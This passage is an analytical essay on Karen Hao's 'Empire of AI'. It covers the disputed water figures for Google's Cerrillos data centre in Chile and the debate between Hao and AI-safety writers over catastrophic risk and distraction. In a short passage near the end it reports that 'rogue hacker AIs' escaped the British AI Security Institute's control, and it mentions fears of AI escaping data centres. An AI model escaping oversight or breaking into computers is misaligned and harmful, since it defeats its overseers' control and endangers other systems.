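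The other main objection is that host countries agree to all this. Masley sees data centres abroad as part of "a simple trade" in which a country gives up some water and gets an industry it can tax. His best figures are from Maricopa County in Arizona, where golf courses use about 30 times as much water as data centres and bring in less tax. He has no such figures for Chile, where the experts in El Dínamo's *La batalla por los data centers* (2026) expect data centres to create few jobs.

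A trade also requires the consent of the people it burdens. Uruguayans could not weigh the burden while the ministry was hiding the water figure. In Chile, Hao says, Google's headquarters sent people who spoke only English to calm the opposition. The activist Tania Rodríguez gives her view of the bargain in Rüsberg's interview *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests*. Still, Chile's elected governments have wanted these investments, and some local opponents dropped their legal claims around the time Google offered to cool the building with air. The objection holds better for governments than for nearby residents, who did not all want the same thing.

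### The Cerrillos error

Those neighbours live in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in Santiago. Chile's dictatorship had privatised most of the country's water, but Cerrillos still had a public supplier, SMAPA. In 2019, nine years into a drought, members of the local water group Mosacat went through Google's 347-page filing and found that the data centre could use 169 litres of water a second. Over a year that comes to

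169 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 = 5,329,584,000 litres.

Hao wanted to give readers a sense of scale. SMAPA had answered a freedom of information request by putting residential use in Cerrillos at 5,097,946 litres in 2019, so she divided one number by the other:

5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 ≈ 1,045.

The book therefore said that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population. Dividing SMAPA's figure by the number of residents exposes the problem:

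5,097,946 ÷ 365 ÷ 88,000 ≈ 0.16 litres a day.

That is less than a glass of water per person a day for all uses. Masley, who runs a Washington organization for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), noticed this in November 2025. He also found a local government document that gave the 2019 supply for Cerrillos, neighbouring Maipú and part of a third municipality as 54,148,639 cubic metres. For roughly 650,000 people, that is about 230 litres per person per day, including business use. He guessed that Hao had confused cubic metres with litres.

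The confusion turned out to be SMAPA's. Hao had thought the figure strange before publication, and her Chilean collaborator had asked SMAPA about the units but got no answer. Journalists and organizations who had followed the case told them the number was right, so they used it. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, and the corrected sum is

5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946,720 ≈ 1.045.

The corrected figures imply that each resident uses 159 litres a day, which is plausible. In a post of 17 December, Hao (2025) took full responsibility for the error and thanked Masley. The new sentence says that the data centre could use more water than the whole population of Cerrillos. Her endnote had shown the division in full, which made the mistake easy to find, but the mistake went uncorrected for six months and she repeated it in interviews.

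### How much water would it have used?

The 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw, and Masley thinks the data centre would have used far less. Companies ask for enough to cover the hottest day with every server running. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had the same daily maximum and used about 20 percent of it. He therefore assumed a round million gallons a day for the Cerrillos data centre, and concluded that it would have used about 0.22 times as much water as the city.

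He also miscalculates the annual total. A million gallons a day is about 3.8 million litres, or 1.387 billion litres a year, but he gives 1.767 billion. The 0.22 seems to come from a different calculation. He put the data centre at 3 percent of the whole water system, equated that with 19,500 of its 650,000 customers, and divided by the 88,000 people of Cerrillos. Dividing directly by household use gives slightly different answers.

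| Assumption | Litres a year | Compared with residents' use |
|---|---|---|
| Full permitted amount | 5.33 billion | 1.045 |
| One million gallons a day | 1.39 billion | 0.27 |
| 20 percent of the permitted amount | 1.07 billion | 0.21 |
| Actual use at Google's Quilicura data centre, 2024 | 0.46 billion | 0.09 |

The slip hardly affects his point. Hao kept the full amount because researchers do not agree on what discount to apply to a building that does not exist, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon in Spain for 48 percent more water at three existing data centres, citing rising temperatures.

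Her wording, "could use", is accurate, but it compares the most water the data centre could use with what residents actually used in an ordinary year, and many readers will take the maximum for a forecast. Masley's discount rests on one site in Oregon. The Quilicura data centre, also in Santiago, suggests he is closer to the truth, though it may differ from the Cerrillos plan in size and design. A fair wording would have been that the data centre could use as much water as all the residents, but would probably use much less.

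An accurate number can look large or small depending on the comparison. While OpenAI was training GPT-4 in Iowa, Microsoft's data centres there used 11.5 million gallons of water in a month. Hao correctly reports that this was 6 percent of the district's water, and Masley correctly equates it to the needs of 14 acres of corn. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that data centres' water use is not a nationwide crisis in America, but that building them where water is already short will be "a big problem".

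### Withdrawal and consumption

Hao's second correction concerns global water use. Water withdrawal is all the water that users take from a source, and water consumption is the part they do not return, usually because it evaporates. For example, a power station can withdraw a lot of river water for cooling and return most of it.

Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion. Hao wrote that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons, which is the withdrawal range converted to gallons and about 11 times the study's estimate of consumption. She has changed the word to "use" and now compares the total with half of the United Kingdom's annual water withdrawal.

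She added that the water goes to generating electricity as well as cooling servers. In the old passage, the figure followed a discussion of drinking water, so readers could easily assume that the whole trillion gallons was drinkable. Masley calculates that only about 3 percent would be. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied computing's water use, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks data centres' totals should leave out the water used by power stations, because other industries do not usually count the water used to generate their electricity.

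Masley welcomed both corrections and praised Hao for engaging with him, though he still disagrees with parts of her presentation.

### What happened in Cerrillos

Google got its environmental approval in February 2020. Residents and the municipality challenged it over water and air quality, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v Evaluation Commission*. The municipality and thirteen residents later withdrew, leaving one resident to continue the challenge.

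She won in part. On 26 February 2024 the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), an environmental court in Santiago, found that the project's effect on the Central Santiago Aquifer had not been properly evaluated. Google could not build until it had redone the assessment to include climate change. The 169 litres a second was to be groundwater, so the court needed to know how much could be drawn from the aquifer in a long drought. Neither Hao's nor Masley's comparison with household use shows this. In September 2024 Google gave up the original design, as Roa Núñez recounts in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (2026).

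In mid-2026 Google returned to the same site with a $200 million project. *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Parra, 2026) reported that it would have 63 air-cooled chillers instead of water cooling, along with 44 emergency generators and almost 700 tonnes of diesel. Under the old rules, storing more than 80 tonnes required an environmental assessment, but a decree published that January had raised the limit to 1,000 tonnes. In October the environmental service ruled that Google needed no assessment, according to BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026).

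Mosacat and other groups had already asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile. In their letter, which Roa Núñez quotes, they say that the government raised the limits for storing fuel but not for producing it, and that data centres only store it. This is the closest the Chilean case comes to Hao's East India parallel. But the groups infer the government's motive from which limits it changed, and a government eager for investment might have changed them without any company asking.

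In November, residents were worried about noise, heat and possible diesel leaks into the aquifer, and asked the regional government to pay for an independent study, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026).

Water has become a smaller part of the argument over data centres across Chile. The head of the industry association says no data centre installed in the past five years consumes water continuously, according to GDA's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?* (September 2026). She has an interest in saying so, but the environmental group FIMA sees the same trend and credits the communities that protested. Google's older Quilicura site still consumed about 461 million litres in 2024. Cooling with less water generally takes more electricity, which is also scarce in Santiago. El Dínamo reports that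 water stress and full substations have held up six projects.

FIMA bases its view on the plans that companies submit for environmental assessment. Since the January decree, a data centre like the one in Cerrillos no longer has to submit these plans.

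## Hao's criticism of AI safety and the replies

Andy Masley, who found the error in Hao's water figures, comes from effective altruism, a movement she criticises in the same book. Many effective altruists work on AI safety, which is research and advocacy to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Hao thinks the fear of losing control of AI has served the companies that build it.

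### Boomers and doomers

Those companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), Hao says that AGI is not "scientifically grounded". Scientists do not agree on what human intelligence is, so they cannot measure whether a machine has it. She told The Intercept (2026) that OpenAI can therefore describe AGI to suit each audience. By her account, Altman promises consumers a marvellous digital assistant and tells Congress that AGI will cure cancer. An agreement with Microsoft, she says, defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in revenue.

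Hao sorts believers in AGI into "boomers", who expect it to bring abundance, and "doomers", who fear it will bring catastrophe. She calls both movements "quasi-religious" because neither can explain how its future would come about. When she asked a boomer how AGI would feed people who have no food, he said it might help the middle class, then suggested cash payouts, but could not say how the money would reach people. In her account, doomers believe that human intelligence is entirely computation, so enough data and computers will reproduce it. They think machines would soon overtake us because machines could share what they learn perfectly, while people misunderstand one another. They also argue that no species has ever ruled a superior one, so the machines would end up in charge. Hao objects that nobody explains how the machines would get control of the physical world, or whether they would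 have bodies.

She also has evidence that people in the AI industry hold their beliefs fervently. In Bellan's *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* (2025), she says that some of her interviewees' voices were "shaking" with belief in AGI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, twice burned a wooden effigy of a deceitful superintelligence at company retreats, according to Deck's review in The Nation (2025). In 2013 Altman wrote on his blog that the best way to build a religion was to build a company. This fervour does not show that their beliefs are false.

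Boomers and doomers agree that AGI is possible and near. Hao argues that both conclude they must control it themselves. If AGI in the wrong hands could destroy humanity, the "good" company must build it first, and it needs everyone's data, land and electricity to do that. This is why she thinks profit alone cannot explain the industry, and why she told The Intercept that "colonialism is the fusion of capital and ideology."

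Hao argues that fear of a future catastrophe also draws attention away from the people AI is harming now. Her main example is Altman's testimony to the Senate during the Biden administration. Senators asked about jobs, the environment and copyright, and he told them, in her paraphrase, to worry about rogue AI systems escaping from data centres. When he testified again under Trump, he asked for light regulation so that America could beat China. Altman evidently had several arguments for leaving current products alone and did not depend on the one about catastrophe.

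Other critics still make the same charge. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna told KQED that AI's boosters and doomers are two sides of the same coin. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) points to data centres and AI weapons. Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* calls extinction a story the industry has imposed.

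### Bicycles and rockets

*Empire of AI, an appreciation* quotes a passage of the book in which Hao rejects the idea that people can benefit from AI only by giving up their privacy, their agency and the value of their work. She compares the word "AI" to "transportation", which covers everything from a bicycle to a rocket. She says companies advertise the benefits of the bicycle while building the rocket.

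Her "bicycles" are models that do one task, learn from small, carefully chosen datasets, and need little computing power. Some find early signs of cancer in medical scans. Others help an electricity grid take in more renewable energy or, like Te Hiku's, transcribe te reo Māori. She wants the people a system would affect to decide whether anyone should build it at all, and to see their data, water and schools as things they can refuse to hand over.

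The example she gives most often is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, which earned its developers a Nobel Prize in 2024. It learned from protein data instead of the whole internet, so nobody had to read abusive text to clean the data. AlphaFold supports her argument for specialised systems because it shows that task-specific AI need not be trivial. But it doesn't support her argument for local control, because it came from a Google laboratory that, by Hao's own account, was already talking about AGI when OpenAI began.

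She also cites DeepSeek as proof that companies do not need such enormous scale. This Chinese model matched American ones in early 2025 after training that reportedly cost about $6 million, which suggests that American companies were spending more than they had to. But DeepSeek is still a general-purpose model, the kind Hao compares to a rocket.

### Replies from the safety side

Transformer, a newsletter that covers AI safety and policy, published one of the most direct replies in its *Book Review* the day before the book came out. The reviewer argues that AGI can be defined without defining intelligence, because most definitions describe what a system can do. OpenAI, for instance, defines it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Hao cites that definition when she argues that OpenAI wants to automate jobs away, so in the reviewer's view she cannot also treat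 the term as meaningless. The reviewer also complains that she dismisses catastrophic risks as speculative, as if nobody should prepare for a danger until it arrives.

The philosopher Huw Price answered similar criticism in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), after the Washington Post quoted critics who found claims about AI risk "closer to a religion than research". Price argues that the larger a possible catastrophe is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. The usual objection is that people would then have to worry about any disaster someone can imagine. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that governments routinely plan for risks of around 1 percent.

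That post is a reply to the novelist Cory Doctorow, who also calls catastrophic risk a distraction, but most of it applies to Hao. Its author presents the case for catastrophe as a chain of claims that people can dispute one at a time, and argues that critics should say which claim is wrong. Two of the claims are that models have improved fairly predictably with more data and computing power, and that they can complete longer and longer software tasks. The author also argues that an AI does not have to be conscious to be dangerous, since a virus is not conscious either. This is a fair answer to the word "religion", but it does not show that every claim is true, and the author admits that a reasonable person could side with the sceptics.

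Hao's claim that both camps want to control AGI is wrong about some of the most worried people. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sums up the view of doomers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky that building a superintelligence leads to extinction by default, so "our only hope is not to try". The journalist Garrison Lovely takes AI risk seriously and also writes about corporate power. His book *Obsolete*, reviewed in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), describes a trillion-dollar race to replace human workers. In July 2026, Lovely argued in "We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence" that a letter from AI company employees did not go far enough. Hao's description better fits people who fear AGI and build it anyway, such as Anthropic's founders.

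Safety advocates have found her reporting on Altman useful. *Sam Altman’s track record of manipulation*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, recommends the book and quotes from it to argue that he has too much power. In one passage, Altman praised OpenAI's safety procedures to the board in 2022 but did not mention that Microsoft had already released GPT-4 to some users in India without the required approval. The post uses this to show that Altman misleads the people who are supposed to oversee him. It is also a case of a company trying out an unfinished system on people in the Global South. The post does not discuss that, but its author apologises for the irony of focusing on Altman when the book is about people whom the industry ignores.

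Few safety advocates have answered the colonialism charge itself. Transformer's reviewer praises Hao's portraits of the Kenyan workers but finds her comparisons with slavery and colonialism distasteful, and thinks they may trivialise past horrors. Hao herself warned in 2022 that such comparisons could do this. The reviewer does not examine her four parallels one by one. Tufte (2026), a reader interested in AI safety, changed his mind about several things after reading the book but had reservations about the empire metaphor. Masley's reply is the most detailed, and is mostly about water.

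The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the safety movement's origins are part of the problem. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), published before Hao's book, they trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, people who want to build AGI and people who want to make it safe share a tradition and a vision of utopia. They also argue that engineers cannot test a system for safety if it has no defined purpose, and they want systems with limited, clearly stated uses.

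Yudkowsky's life gives some support to the historical part of the argument. According to the magazine Arc, he wrote in 1998 that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", and two years later he founded an institute to hasten it. He later decided that AI could destroy humanity. The two camps do have common origins, but an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Gebru and Torres's point about testing doesn't depend on this history and is harder to answer.

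### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the charge on ordinary readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ only in subject.

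Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on these ratings. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because testing many hypotheses will produce some flukes.

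| Rating | Scale | First result | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.25 (*p* = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |

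The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people, the other three ratings should have fallen. Only one fell, in May, and the larger June experiment did not replicate that drop. In June, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The title is slightly stronger than these results justify, because they show no consistent distraction but cannot rule out a small one.

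Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the finding "rather definitive" in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. He thinks that learning one reason to fear a technology seldom makes people less worried about other reasons. A commenter replied that the experiment had tested only one direction, and that worry about present harms might still distract people from the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz holds a similar view. He says disputes over AI ethics have made "safety" such an unwelcome word in Washington that officials will hardly listen to warnings about catastrophe.

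But Hao's example was a Senate hearing, and five headlines are weak evidence of what senators do. A survey also can't show which research gets funded or which experts governments consult. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists these as open questions. Answering them would require counting things like grants, hearings and clauses in laws before and after 2023, when warnings of extinction became prominent.

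Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has often criticised hype about AI, responded to the study by admitting he had been wrong about distraction, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He said that since Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners for safety and for AI ethics had often benefited from each other's policy efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's judgement, but he had previously argued the opposite.

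*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction argument premise by premise and rejects most of it. It concedes that talk of catastrophe could distract if it were very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms. Hao describes Altman's testimony in similar terms. Her criticism is therefore much stronger against a chief executive with products to protect than against people who want him to stop.

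Safety advocates have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health.

### Is AGI only a belief?

Hao is right that AGI has no agreed definition. Altman supported this point in 2024 by saying that OpenAI no longer expected a clear moment when it would reach AGI, though its deal with Microsoft had assumed one.

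She has less support for her claim that 75 percent of AI researchers do not think we are on the path to AGI. She seems to mean a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher could think that and still expect AGI to come from new methods. The survey was also done before models gained most of their current abilities.

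Researchers don't need a theory of intelligence to measure what a model can do. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. The projects are a sample of freelance work, and most jobs involve other things too, but OpenAI's definition of AGI is about paid work. The low score fits Hao's remark, earlier in 2025, that executives were laying people off more because AI seemed capable than because it was. But it describes the agents of 2025, and researchers can repeat the test on each new model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete. *Doctorow’s Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety* takes METR's results as a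 sign of continuing progress, but calls them somewhat contested.

The dangers are also partly observable. In August 2026 Lovely reported that the British government's AI Security Institute had lost control of "rogue hacker AIs", and asked why this kept happening. This partly answers Hao's question about bodies, because software can break into other computers without a body.

None of this proves that AI will become superintelligent or kill anyone, and some doomers are more confident than this evidence justifies. But people can investigate an incident like that one and argue about its causes, so it is hard to call the whole worry a matter of faith.

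### Whose priorities count

The first of the international AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Its government organised it around seven themes, including safe and trusted AI and "democratizing AI resources", or giving more countries access to the data, chips and models that a few companies control.

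Before the summit, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published an interview with Hao in a series it produced with the Aapti Institute in India and a group called The Maybe. In it, she objects to calling poor countries "data rich" because, she says, the phrase encourages them to give up their data, minerals and labour in exchange for inclusion. She understands why they accept, since colonial rule left them with little capital to offer instead. But she thinks every country except the United States and China should stop trying to compete on large models and start from its own problems. As African examples, she cites Masakhane and Deep Learning Indaba, which she credits with asking how Africans could design AI for Africans, including to preserve their languages.

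Hao's advice conflicts with India's theme, because a government that wants wider access to chips and models wants more of what she tells it to refuse. Refusal also has a drawback, since people will use foreign chatbots whether or not their own country builds one. But a government's wish for access does not establish what its people want, as the case of Google's neighbours in Cerrillos shows, and neither does the opinion of Hao, an American who lives in Hong Kong.

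*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) comes closest to applying the colonial criticism to AI safety. It objects to rich countries ranking extinction as the most important risk, arguing that this attracts investment to the digital economy while ignoring people who are already suffering. It also argues that the usual list of immediate harms doesn't describe the Global South's situation well, and mentions the misinformation that spread in Kenya before large language models existed. But the paper argues against dismissing existential risk entirely.

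A safety advocate could reply that the AI race is itself an extreme case of what Hao calls colonial, because powerful people are imposing a danger on others without asking. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill live in the Global South, and they have no say in whether a few American and Chinese companies take the risk. Neither Transformer's reviewer nor Mowshowitz makes this argument.
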